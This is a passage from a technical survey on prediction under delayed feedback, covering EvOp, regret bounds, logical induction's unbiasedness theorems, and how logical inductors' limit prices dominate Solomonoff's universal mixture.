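Unlike Garrabrant's average, this mixture changes its weights after each outcome. Suppose one forecaster always gives 0.5 and the other always gives probability 1 to the true outcome. The mixture gives the true outcome a probability of 0.75 in the first round, 0.83 in the second and 0.9 in the third, and its total loss never reaches ln 2. An average with fixed weights gives 0.75 every time, so it loses 0.29 in each round and its regret towards the better forecaster grows without limit.

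Changing the weights also requires knowing the outcomes. If φ₁ and all the later sentences remained unsettled until day 1,000, a mixture of P and P′ would still have equal weights on that day. Even if P′ had been right from the start, the mixture's log loss on the first 1,000 sentences would be about 288 more than that of P′.

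## Outcomes revealed ever later, and the failure of regret

A learner that predicts the results of computations can soon check its predictions about the short ones, but has to wait longer and longer to check the rest. While it waits for a program that takes a year, it makes many more predictions, some of them about programs that take centuries. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied how such delays affect regret. They used random outcomes instead of mathematical ones because the correct probability is clear for a fair coin but debatable for an uncomputed digit of π.

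### Coins that repeat before anyone sees them

In their example, the learner predicts a fair coin once and then sees how it landed. It predicts a second coin 10 times before seeing the result, a third coin 100 times, and the kth coin 10^(k−1) times. All the predictions of one coin are about the same toss, and earlier tosses give no information about it.

Under squared loss, the best forecast is therefore always 0.5, which loses 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who always gives heads a probability of 1 loses nothing when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails, for an average loss of 0.5. The table shows both forecasters over six tosses.

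| Coin | Lands | Predictions so far | Total loss, always 0.5 | Total loss, heads gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | heads | 11 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 3 | tails | 111 | 27.75 | 101 |
| 4 | heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 101 |
| 5 | heads | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 101 |
| 6 | tails | 111,111 | 27,777.75 | 100,101 |

The gambler's expected loss is twice as high, yet its actual loss is much lower after coins 2, 4 and 5. The latest coin always accounts for at least nine-tenths of all predictions so far. When it lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 0.1 per prediction, even if every earlier coin landed tails. The forecaster that always says 0.5 has lost 0.25 per prediction, so its regret is at least 0.15 per prediction. This keeps happening, after about half of all coins.

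If a second gambler always bets on tails, no learner can avoid the problem. However the latest coin lands, one of the two gamblers has lost at most 0.1 per prediction. No learner can know a coin in advance, so every learner has an expected loss of at least 0.25 per prediction. After the last prediction on each coin, the learner's expected regret relative to the better gambler is therefore at least 0.15 per prediction, so average regret can't go to zero.

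A learner could avoid this only by leaning towards the correct side of every coin, but with probability 1 it will lean the wrong way infinitely often. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor give the same 15% for each of these mistakes. That figure is exact for a learner that always forecasts 0.5. For a learner that happened to predict all the earlier coins perfectly, the same arithmetic gives 12.5%.

Exponential weights does badly here. Suppose it starts with equal weights on the two gamblers and the 0.5 forecaster, with η = 0.1. After the fourth coin in the table, the heads gambler has about 47 million times the weight of the 0.5 forecaster, so the learner predicts heads with near certainty for the next two coins. It is right about the fifth, but on the sixth it loses nearly 100,000, compared with 25,000 for the 0.5 forecaster.

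### Giving later predictions less weight

A natural repair is to let the learning rate decay, so that later losses count for less. The usual decay, such as 1/√t, is too slow, because the lucky gambler's lead grows in proportion to t. But if the learner multiplies the loss on the nth prediction by 1/(10n), the multipliers for each coin after the first add up to about 0.23, so all the coins count about equally and the gamblers fall steadily behind.

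This repair fails if the kth coin repeats 10^(10^k) times instead. The multipliers for coin k then add up to about 0.21 × 10^k, which is again nine-tenths of the total so far, and the gamblers' swings return. Multipliers of 1/(n ln n) would work for these coins, but would fail if the coins repeated even more times. Each environment may have a learning rate that works, but choosing it requires knowing the delays in advance. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor compare this to building the right expert into the learner.

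Another repair could be to score joint forecasts. A learner that gives "all heads" and "all tails" a probability of 1/2 each has a total log loss of only ln 2 on one coin, however many times it predicts that coin. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues considered a version of this idea that checks each probability conditional on the earlier answers. They rejected it because the aim is usually to find the probability of one particular sentence. To calculate the probability of the nth sentence, the learner would have to combine up to 2^(n−1) conditional probabilities, one for each possible set of earlier answers, and the many small errors could make the result useless.

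The same pattern can occur in mathematics without any randomness. In a large physics simulation, many parts may depend on the same chaotic subsystem, so predictions about those parts are right or wrong together. *Logical Induction* gives a purely arithmetical example, in which the kth group consists of 10^(k−1) copies of the claim that the Ack(k, k)th digit of π is even, where Ack is the Ackermann function. Ack(k, k) is 3, 7 and 61 for k = 1, 2 and 3, but 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3 for k = 4. Anyone who can't predict such digits should assign probabilities of about 0.5 to the sentences in the later groups, and will then face the same gamblers.

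### Scoring only settled bets

The gamblers get ahead by making many correlated predictions before any of them settles. EvOp, the algorithm that Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor propose, compares experts only on predictions made after the previous one in the comparison has settled. It takes an ordered list of experts, which may abstain from some predictions. To score expert i against expert j, it chooses a whole number m and then repeats three steps:

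1. Find the next prediction on which the two forecasts differ by more than 1/m.
2. Wait until the outcome of that prediction is known, ignoring every prediction in between.
3. Add expert i's loss minus expert j's loss to i's score, and subtract a small allowance.

A lower score is better. Under squared loss the allowance is ε/m², where ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. The allowance favours the expert being judged, so a rival must do clearly better to count as better. EvOp adds i − j − m to each score and takes expert i's worst score over all rivals j and all values of m. This penalises experts further down the list, and it lowers the scores from comparisons with rivals further down the list or at very fine thresholds. EvOp then copies the forecast of the expert whose worst score is lowest.

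Each repeated coin now counts only once. At m = 3, before subtracting the allowance, the heads gambler's score against the 0.5 forecaster rises by 0.75 for tails and falls by 0.25 for heads. With ε = 0.5, the allowance is about 0.06, so the score rises by about 0.19 per coin on average and goes to infinity.

The theorem about EvOp applies when the list of experts contains one that is Bayes-optimal. Such an expert predicts only things that will, with probability 1, eventually be revealed, and each of its forecasts minimises expected loss given the observations so far. With probability 1, the difference between EvOp's loss and the expert's loss tends to 0 on the predictions that the expert makes. This holds for individual predictions, not just on average, even if the expert forecasts only a small part of the sequence. The loss must be strongly convex with a bounded slope. Squared loss meets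 these conditions, but log loss doesn't, because its slope grows without bound near 0 and 1.

The proof first bounds the optimal expert's score. No rival can expect to beat an optimal expert on any test, because each outcome was still unknown when the test began, and the longer a comparison lasts, the more allowances a rival has to overcome. The probability that the optimal expert's score ever passes a given level therefore falls exponentially with that level, so the score stays bounded with probability 1. The proof then shows that if an expert keeps differing from the optimal one by some fixed amount, its score goes to infinity. Only finitely many experts come early enough in the list to compete with a bounded score, so EvOp eventually chooses among experts whose forecasts approach the optimal ones.

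### How long EvOp takes

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor also bound the time this takes for a finite list of experts that always forecast and keep disagreeing. Let g(t) be the time by which the outcome of prediction t is known, and h(t) the time by which the experts have disagreed again after time t. A test that starts at time t ends by time h(g(t)). For EvOp to agree with the optimal expert from some time onwards with probability 1 − p, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to ln(1/p).

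That number is modest in principle, but each test may take far longer than the last. For the 0.5 forecaster and the two gamblers, with squared loss and ε = 0.5, the constants in the proof require about 7,000 tests for 99% confidence. Since each coin allows only one test, this would take about 10^7000 predictions. The figure of 7,000 is a very loose bound, since after 40 coins the chance that the heads gambler is still level or ahead is only about 0.1%. But even 40 coins require more than 10^39 predictions. If the kth coin repeats 10^(10^k) times, the learner must make more than 10^1000 predictions before it sees how the third coin landed.

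According to the paper, calling these bounds "weak" is an understatement. If some predictions are about programs that never finish, g is infinite and there is no bound.

EvOp also needs an optimal expert on the list, because a good but suboptimal expert can do worse than a weaker one on the few predictions EvOp tests. Suppose expert A always gives heads a probability of 0.8, while expert B says 0.5 for the first ten predictions of each coin and 0.9 after that. A's expected squared loss is always 0.34, while B's is 0.25 on the first ten predictions and 0.41 on the rest. Their probabilities differ by 0.3 at first and by only 0.1 later, so any threshold low enough to detect a disagreement detects it immediately. From the second coin onwards, every test therefore falls among the first ten predictions, where B is better. EvOp eventually copies B permanently, although A does better on at least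 90% of the predictions of every coin from the third onwards.

An optimal expert can't lose in this way, because it has the lowest expected loss on every prediction. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor left matching the best available expert to future work.

The theorem was also meant to apply to mathematics, where nothing is random. It does apply to Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every computable test that a random sequence passes with probability 1. But on such a sequence, no computable expert can do better than always predicting 0.5. The useful case would be a sequence that looks random only to experts with limited computing time, and the paper has no satisfactory definition of that. EvOp also has nothing that makes its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.

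### Regret bounds for delayed feedback

Regret can stay small when outcomes are delayed, as long as the delays don't grow too fast. Suppose every outcome arrives d rounds late. The learner can run d + 1 copies of exponential weights and use them in turn, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last prediction before it makes another. Each copy has regret of at most √(T ln N / (2(d + 1))), so their total regret is at most √((d + 1)T ln N / 2). With 16 experts and 1,000 rounds, a delay of nine rounds raises the bound from 37 to 118.

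Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, trace the method to Weinberger and Ordentlich in 2002 and note that the order of its regret can't be improved. An opponent can keep each outcome the same for d + 1 rounds, which turns the game into a shorter one with stakes d + 1 times as high. The repeated coins use the same trick with ever longer delays. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies the regret when an opponent chooses the outcomes, but only adds to it when the outcomes are random in the standard sense, with each round drawn independently.

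When delays vary, regret depends on the total delay D, the sum of the individual delays. For convex losses, Ryabchenko and colleagues obtain regret of order √T + √D, which matches the lower bound. Their learner doesn't need to know the delays in advance. If the outcome of round t arrives about √t rounds late, √D grows like T^0.75, so the average regret still goes to zero.

Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, study experts with prior weights. Their algorithm sets aside part of the weights behind each forecast and updates that part when the outcome arrives. If losses are scaled so that the learner's excess loss in one round is at most 1/2, their results imply that its total excess over an expert with prior weight w is at most

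ln(1/w)/η + η(T + 2D)/4.

This has the same form as the bound without delays, (ln N)/η + ηT/8, with the total delay D added to T. It holds if η is at most 1/(1 + σ), where σ is the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once. If the best η is within this limit, the bound is √((T + 2D) ln(1/w)). For 16 equally weighted experts, 10,000 rounds and a constant delay of ten rounds, the bound is about 763, compared with 167 without delays.

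With the repeated coins, D is about 0.41T² at the end of each coin, so √D is about 0.64T. A regret bound of order √D therefore allows the average regret per round to stay constant forever. For three equally weighted experts, the bound from Qiu and colleagues exceeds 0.9T, but total regret on their scale can never exceed 0.5T.

Squared loss doesn't help either. For curved losses like this one, the best known bound replaces √D with the smaller of √D and σ ln T, but here σ also grows in proportion to T. Ryabchenko and colleagues can also leave out rounds with exceptionally long delays, which adds about 1 to the regret bound for each round left out. That helps if only a few rounds have such delays, but most predictions of the latest coin have long delays.

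*No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* shows that players in a repeated game can still approach an equilibrium, in a weighted average of their play, even when delays make their ordinary regret linear. But a regret bound proportional to T doesn't guarantee that a learner's probabilities will be good.

### Paying for open bets

Logical induction avoids the swings in regret because it values open bets in every plausible world instead of waiting for them to be settled. A simpler market could pay out only when someone proves a sentence, but *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that its prices would be forecasts of provability. If φ is undecidable, shares in φ and "not φ" would never pay out, so both prices should approach 0. Valuing the shares in plausible worlds instead makes the two prices add up to 1 in the limit.

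Suppose the price is always 0.5 and the heads gambler buys one share of "heads" for every prediction. By the end of the kth coin's predictions, the gambler has paid 0.5 × 10^(k−1) for shares that are worthless in some plausible world. This possible loss grows without limit as k increases, so by the same rule the gambler doesn't exploit the prices, however often the latest coin lands heads.

A trader with bounded losses has to cover all of its open bets at once. If it has 1 unit of money and bets on 1,000 sentences about the same coin, it can risk only 1 unit in total, so the bets amount to a single bet. It can't reinvest any winnings until the coin settles, so it can't compound them from day to day as the Kelly bettor can with prompt settlement.

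This weakens the limit that LIA's wealth bound places on prices. In the earlier example of a tenth trader whose forecast is always 0.9, the price of a series of true claims could stay at 0.5 for at most 14 settled bets. If every claim is a repeated coin, the same bound allows 14 mispriced coins, and the fourteenth alone covers 10^13 predictions. The trader, like EvOp's tests, progresses according to the number of settled outcomes, but the trader does so because it has to stay solvent.

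### Two theorems on unbiasedness

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two theorems about the average error of a logical inductor's prices, where the error is the price minus the sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Both concern a sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can generate and that are all eventually proved or disproved from the axioms. The average can be weighted, with weights between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. The weights can depend continuously on the prices, so one could, for example, count only sentences with prices near 0.8.

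The first theorem, recurring unbiasedness, guarantees that the average error has 0 as a limit point, so it comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, though it may move far away in between. If the average converges, it must converge to 0.

For the repeated coins, no stronger result is possible for a learner that prices every sentence at 0.5. After all the predictions about a coin that lands heads, at least nine-tenths of the sentences so far are true, so the average error is between −0.5 and −0.4; for a coin that lands tails, it is between 0.4 and 0.5. When a coin lands differently from the one before, the average error passes through 0 about a tenth of the way through that coin's predictions. Requiring the average error to tend to 0 would therefore rule out the best possible forecasts.

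The proof shows why the theorem allows these swings. Suppose that, from some day onwards, the average underpricing of the sentences since the first day is always more than 2ε. A trader that starts on day k can buy ε/(k + 1) of a share of each sentence, scaled by that sentence's weight, until it has bought one share in total. The sentences it missed before day k can reduce its profit by at most ε, so it still gains more than ε once all its shares settle.

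If the underpricing never ended, a single trader could repeat this from one starting day after another, limiting its open bets, and exploit the prices. So the average error can't stay below any fixed negative number forever or, by the same argument, above any fixed positive one. Since each new sentence changes the average less and less, the average must eventually pass close to 0 whenever it changes sign. But if overpriced and underpriced stretches alternate, the trader may still be buying when the underpricing ends, so its profit isn't guaranteed.

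The second theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, is the one mentioned earlier, in which the average error tends to 0 for claims that settle promptly. The weighted average may include only predictions made on a sparse series of days f(1), f(2), …, where the truth of the sentence priced on day f(n) can be computed in time proportional to f(n + 1). When every outcome is known before the next prediction, as for Kusum's oracle-based predictor, no predictions have to be left out. For the repeated coins, the average can include only one sentence per coin, and for the digits of π it has to leave out most of the coins as well. After a sentence about the fourth digit, the average can't include another until a program could have computed that digit, and by then the learner has priced an enormous number of later groups.

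Unlike the first two, a third theorem in *Logical Induction* determines the prices of individual sentences, provided the sequence looks random. It uses only patient weights, which put a limited total weight on the days between n and some later day f(n), so no single coin can dominate the average. Suppose a rule for assigning probabilities can be computed in polynomial time as a continuous function of the prices, and its average error tends to 0 under all such weights. Then the difference between the learner's price for the nth sentence on day n and the rule's probability also tends to 0. If the digits of π at the Ackermann positions are as unpredictable as they seem, the prices in the example therefore approach 0.5, even while the average error keeps swinging.

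This is close to EvOp's guarantee and depends on a similar assumption. EvOp's guarantee requires an optimal expert on its list, while the logical inductor's requires an efficient rule in which no patient weighting reveals a bias. If the best efficient rule still has a detectable bias, neither theorem guarantees that the learner will do as well as that rule.

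## Solomonoff's mixture and the theorem that logical inductors dominate it

No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limits of a logical inductor's prices do at least as well, up to a constant factor.

### The universal mixture

Solomonoff's mixture M gives each string x the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when its input is random. The computer reads bits from an endless tape, each set by tossing a fair coin, and prints bits that it never erases. For example, if a program of 100 bits prints 1s forever, the tape begins with that program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. M therefore gives a string of n 1s a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however large n is, while n fair coin tosses would produce that string with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

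On some tapes, the computer prints a few bits and then runs forever without printing another. The probability of those tapes counts towards the string already printed but not towards either of its extensions, which makes M a semimeasure.

One can also write M as a mixture of the kind that exponential weights uses under log loss:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

Here ν ranges over all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, and K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. In the programming language used, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

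Now let μ be any computable source, meaning a rule that gives every string a probability and that a program can calculate. M dominates μ, as any mixture dominates its members:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), up to a constant factor.

On every string, M's log-loss regret relative to μ is then at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. If μ has a 100-bit program, the bound is about 69 nats plus the constant.

The bound depends on the choice of universal computer. If one computer needs 200 extra bits to imitate another, switching between them can change the bound by 139. Sterkenburg notes that the complexity of a particular string can differ between two computers by an arbitrarily large amount.

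### From bounded regret to accurate forecasts

If μ gives probability 1 to a single infinite sequence, such as the binary digits of π, then μ has no loss on that sequence, and M's total loss on it is at most K(μ) ln 2. Each time M gives the correct bit a probability of 0.5 or less, its loss is at least ln 2. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, this can happen at most 100 times. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the same limit, K(μ) ln 2, for the sum over all rounds of 1 minus the probability M gives the correct bit.

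If the source is random, M can't predict each bit, but its forecasts can approach the source's own probabilities. Suppose that in some round μ gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, and M gives it q. If μ really generates the data, M's expected regret in that round is at least

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is never less than 2(p − q)². With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, for instance, the expression equals 0.0204, and 2(p − q)² is 0.02. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out this inequality and the rule for adding up the rounds. The expected total regret is at most K(μ) ln 2, so

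expected sum of (p − q)² over all rounds ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2,

again leaving out the constant. For a 100-bit source, the sum is at most about 35. M's forecasts can therefore be off by 0.1 or more in at most about 3,500 rounds on average, out of infinitely many. The bound doesn't determine when those rounds occur. It also requires a source that gives probabilities for every bit, and M can fail to learn a rule that covers only some of them.

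### Putnam's diagonal argument

M is uncomputable, and no other mixture could avoid this problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the reason in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct an inductive logic. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 0.5, so it loses at least 0.69 in every round, or at least 693 in the first 1,000. A rival program that runs the predictor and gives probability 1 to the bit chosen by this rule has no loss.

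The rival's program is only slightly longer than the predictor's. If the predictor's program is 10,000 bits long, M's total loss on this sequence never goes much above 6,900, while the predictor's total loss passes that figure after about 10,000 rounds and keeps growing.

No program can list all the computable measures, whose probabilities for the next symbol always sum to one. If one could, another program could compute their mixture, which would be a computable predictor that matches every computable rival, and Putnam's argument rules that out. Solomonoff and Levin therefore admitted semimeasures as well. A program can list this larger class because it no longer matters which programs eventually stop printing.

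A program can approximate M from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But M's forecast that the next bit is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both numbers rise as the approximation improves, so the estimated ratio can move either way. Sterkenburg shows that the forecasts can't be approximated from below. If they could, a program could print 1s until it found that the forecast for another 1 was above 0.5, then print a 0, and repeat this forever. The sequence would be computable, yet M would give each of those 0s a probability below 0.5, which contradicts the bound on M's total loss.

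*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* covers the more general question of which classes contain a member that dominates every member of another class. It sorts measures and semimeasures into seven classes by how a program can compute or approximate them. The 49 pairs of classes reduce to four basic questions, and the answer to two of them is yes.

An oracle that can tell whether any program will finish doesn't solve the problem, because the diagonal argument then applies to predictors that consult the oracle. Kusum instead uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A program building a diagonal sequence would have to ask whether a forecast is above or below 0.5, and the oracle may answer at random when the forecast is exactly 0.5. With this oracle, a class of proper probability measures can include one that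 dominates the whole class. The random answers serve much the same purpose as the rule that traders' orders must be continuous in the prices.

### Computable approximations

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two common defenses of Solomonoff's method conflict. Defenders point to computable approximations when critics object that M is uncomputable, and they answer the objection that M depends on the choice of universal computer by saying that all versions of M converge to the same forecasts as data accumulate. The paper cites Putnam's argument, which shows that a computable approximation doesn't always converge.

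Li and Teng calculate how much a small approximation error can increase squared error. They let η be the approximation's expected extra log loss, in bits, on data drawn from the mixture. Averaged over sources by prior weight, the increase is only of order η, but for a single source μ it can be of order η × 2^K(μ).

Suppose the mixture gives an opening string a probability of one in a million. An approximation copies the mixture everywhere except after that opening, where it forecasts 0.5 for each of the next 1,000 bits. Once the opening has occurred, each changed forecast adds at most one bit of expected loss, so η is at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001. But if a deterministic source begins with that opening, the approximation is off by 0.5 on all 1,000 bits, even if the mixture would have predicted them almost perfectly.

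Li and Teng prove that if η is finite, the expected total squared error is finite for every computable source. A computable predictor's total squared error on its own diagonal sequence is infinite, so its η must be infinite over an endless run.

### Limit prices on fresh symbols

Putnam's argument also applies to a logical inductor's daily prices. For example, Garrabrant's proof on averages uses sentences about their own prices. A slow enough program can predict these sentences perfectly, even though the inductor's prices for them tend to 1/2.

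The argument doesn't apply to the limits of the prices, because these need not be computable. The price of every sentence φ has a limit, written P∞(φ). If a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a trader could buy at the low points and sell at the high points forever.

To use limit prices for predicting bits, add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, each of which can be true or false and none of which appears in the axioms. The probability of the string 011 is then the limit price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that

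P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for every finite string x.

The limit prices, used as forecasts, have log-loss regret of at most ln(1/C) relative to M. Their regret relative to any computable source μ is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, and the bound on squared error extends to them in the same way.

The axioms never settle any of these sentences, so a guarantee based only on settled bets would be empty here. The theorem depends on valuing the shares in plausible worlds, because on every day, every string of bits holds in some plausible world.

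### How the proof works

The proof starts from a lemma that no efficient program can run, against a logical inductor, a trader for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that trader k never risks more than 1 unit but at some point is worth at least k in a plausible world. If a program could do this, a single trader could copy the trades of trader j × 2ʲ, scaled down by a factor of 2ʲ, for every j at once. It would never lose more than 1 unit in total, but for every j it would at some point be worth at least j − 1 in a plausible world. It would therefore exploit the prices, which no efficient trader can do against a logical inductor.

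Suppose that no constant C works, so that for every C some string x has a limit price below C · M(x). Trader k starts with 1 unit of money. Each day it calculates, in polynomial time, a lower bound on M for each string in a growing list. It buys shares in any string whose price is less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of that bound. The bounds may be far too low at first, but they approach M, so the trader will eventually find any string whose price stays too low.

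By then, the trader may hold shares in thousands of strings that can't all occur. Garrabrant and colleagues average the value of its holdings over all strings, weighted by M, to show that the holdings pay enough in at least one world. A share in x has an average value of M(x), which is more than 2(k + 1) times its price. By the time the trader has spent half its money, or sooner if the shares are extremely cheap, its holdings have an average value of at least k + 1. They must therefore be worth at least k + 1 for some string, and that string holds in a plausible world. The shares cost at most 1, so trader k is worth at least k there. This would hold for every k, which contradicts the lemma.

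The criterion alone gives no value for C, but LIA's wealth bound does. Suppose the combined trader in the lemma is tenth on LIA's list and starts with j = 3, so it makes no trades before day 24. Its losses stay below 1, so its profit must stay below 3,072. If the trader with k = 3,073 × 2³⁰⁷³ ever became worth k, the combined trader would exceed this limit. Following the proof with this k gives C = 1/(8(k + 1)), or about 10⁻⁹²⁹. The regret relative to M is then at most about 2,140 for strings of every length.

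### Occam bounds

A similar proof gives a bound for individual sentences. Let κ(φ) be the length of the shortest program that prints φ, using the same kind of code as before. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0, which may differ from the one above, such that

- P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the axioms don't refute φ;
- P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the axioms don't prove φ.

These are the Occam bounds, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations. For example, Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so the sentence's limit price lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the proof, a trader spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) on each underpriced sentence φ. These amounts add up to at most 1, so a budget of 1 is enough to cover every sentence in the language.

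For strings, the domination theorem can give a much better lower bound than the Occam bound. The sentence "the first n bits are all 1" usually takes a longer program to print as n grows, because the program has to specify n, so its Occam bound tends to 0. M gives these strings a probability that never falls below a fixed positive number, and the domination theorem implies that the limit prices also stay above a fixed positive number.

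### Why the dominance is strict

M does not dominate the limit prices. For any constant C, some string x satisfies P∞(x) > C · M(x). The difference comes from infinite strings that encode completions of Peano arithmetic. A completion is a consistent set of sentences that includes all the theorems and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. The nth bit of the string is 1 if the nth sentence belongs to the completion and 0 if it doesn't.

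A program can list the conditions that such a string must meet, and each condition involves only finitely many bits. For each n, consider the sentence stating that the symbols b₁, b₂ and so on meet the first n conditions. Trader k buys shares in these sentences when their price is below 1/(k + 1), up to a total of k + 1 shares, so it never spends more than 1. All the conditions can hold together, so if it buys all k + 1 shares, they are worth k + 1 in some plausible world. By the lemma, the traders in this family can't all succeed. Therefore the limit price of every one of these sentences is at least some fixed ε > 0, and the completions together have positive probability.

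M gives the completions a total probability of 0. Suppose it gave 0.1 to the strings that have a 1 for every theorem and a 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, which include all the completions. Then some finite set of openings, with a total probability of at most 0.12, would cover all these strings. A program could classify the nth sentence by running the approximation of M until it found a probability of 0.08 on strings that start with one of these openings and include the nth bit. It would then take the majority value of that bit, weighted by probability. If the majority were wrong, strings with an error would have at least 0.04 of the 0.12, which would leave at most 0.08 for strings without errors. But strings without errors have 0.1, so the majority is never wrong.

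The program would then output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. No program can do that. Otherwise, one could write a second program, D, that runs it on the sentence "D prints 1", then prints 0 if the output is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". D halts, so Peano arithmetic can prove what D prints, which contradicts the first program's output. Garrabrant and colleagues give a version of this proof using programs that halt and output 0 or 1.

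This also rules out a simpler approach to logical uncertainty, which is to list all sentences, treat their truth values as a string of bits, and condition M on more axioms each day. M's probability that all the axioms so far are true tends to 0, so the conditional probabilities may behave badly.

### The limit prices are out of reach

The limit prices are a coherent probability over arithmetic, meaning that every theorem has probability 1 and the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) that no probability with these properties is computable. If one were, a program could go through all the sentences in order, adding each one or its negation to a list while keeping the probability that the whole list is true above zero. At least one choice always works, and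 the program could find one by calculating the probabilities precisely enough. The resulting list would be a computable completion of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

No program can approximate a coherent probability from below either, because it could then compute the probability to any desired accuracy. A rising lower estimate for "not φ" gives a falling upper estimate for φ, so the program would have estimates from both sides. A program can approximate M from below because M is a semimeasure, so a lower estimate for one extension of a string gives no upper estimate for the other.

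A coherent probability over arithmetic can at best be computable in the limit, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right value, but with no computable rate of convergence. A logical inductor's daily prices are a series of this kind. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities of little use to finite reasoners, for whom narrowly missing computability is as bad as missing it by a lot.

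Their criticism applies to the limit prices alone, but logical induction also constrains the prices before the limit. For example, if a polynomial-time program lists one theorem a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if its proof is too long to have been found by then. But the guarantee for prices on day n covers only patterns that an efficiently computable trader can use. The domination theorem covers every computable pattern because its traders can wait as long as they need for their estimates of M to improve.

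Suppose the nth bit of a computable sequence takes about 2ⁿ steps to work out, and no efficient trader can predict it better than by guessing. Then the price of "the nth bit is 1" may be close to 0.5 on day n, for every large n. Waiting longer helps. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that the prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. On day 2^(2ⁿ), an efficient trader's polynomial running time is more than exponential in n, so the trader can carry out an exponential-time trader's calculations. For the tenth bit, that day is 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, although the bit takes only about 1,000 steps to compute.

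No computable rule for how long to wait works for every computable pattern. If a learner forecasts each bit from the prices on a later day, and a program can calculate which day to use, the whole procedure is a computable predictor. By Putnam's argument, it therefore fails on some computable sequence.

### Using the limit prices as a market

*No constant distribution can be a logical inductor* proves that constant prices can never meet the logical induction criterion. So even if someone could obtain the limit prices, offering them every day from the start would not produce a logical inductor.

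There are 2^m strings of m bits, and their limit prices add up to 1, so at least one string costs 2^(−m) or less. A trader can go through the strings one at a time, each day selling its holdings and spending 1 unit on the next string. Since prices never change, it gets its money back whenever it sells, so it can never be down by more than 1. When it reaches the cheapest string of 10 bits, it holds at least 1,024 shares, each worth 1 in some plausible world. With longer strings, the possible profit grows without limit, so the trader exploits the prices. Against a real logical inductor, the price may change before the trader sells, and losses can add up.

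The trader can even make unlimited profits in a single world. We build that world's sequence by starting with the empty string and always adding the bit whose extension has the lower limit price, so that the price at least halves each time. This is Putnam's diagonal sequence for the limit prices. No program can list it, because if one could, the limit prices of its opening strings would stay above some fixed positive number.

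The dominance guarantee still holds on this sequence. The limit prices lose at least 0.69 per bit, but every computable source also predicts the sequence badly, so the prices' regret relative to each source stays below the bound for that source. The criterion is stricter because the trader only has to hold low-priced shares in one of the sequence's opening strings for a day while that string is still plausible, which doesn't require predicting the sequence.

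According to the post, this suggests that the criterion may be too strong, since it restricts how prices approach their limits as well as the limits themselves. Under one proposed change, a trader would count as exploiting the prices only if the set of worlds where its profit is unbounded has positive probability under some suitable measure. The trader's special world above has a limit price of 0, so the trader's profits there would no longer matter.

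The other proposal would require the trader's value to tend to infinity in some world. The trader above would fail this test, because its value jumps on the days when it holds the right string and then falls back. A reply to the post sketches a different trader that would pass the test against constant prices. It spends 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to buy shares in longer and longer conjunctions, choosing the sentences so that a share in each conjunction costs no more than the amount spent on it. Each purchase buys at least one share, so if all the sentences are true, the trader's value grows without limit, although it spends only 1 unit in total.

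## Experts that predict only some of the data

The bound on M's errors applies to data from a source that gives a probability for every bit, but many useful rules cover only some of the data. For example, in a sequence such as 00 11 11 00 11, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Anyone who looks at a few pairs will start to predict the even-numbered bits correctly, even if an opponent chooses the odd-numbered bits or no program could generate them.

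*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives a practical version of this problem. A learner sees an image of a character, predicts which character it is, and then finds out the answer. The rule that links images to characters may be fairly simple even if no simple model generates the images.

### Why dominance is not enough

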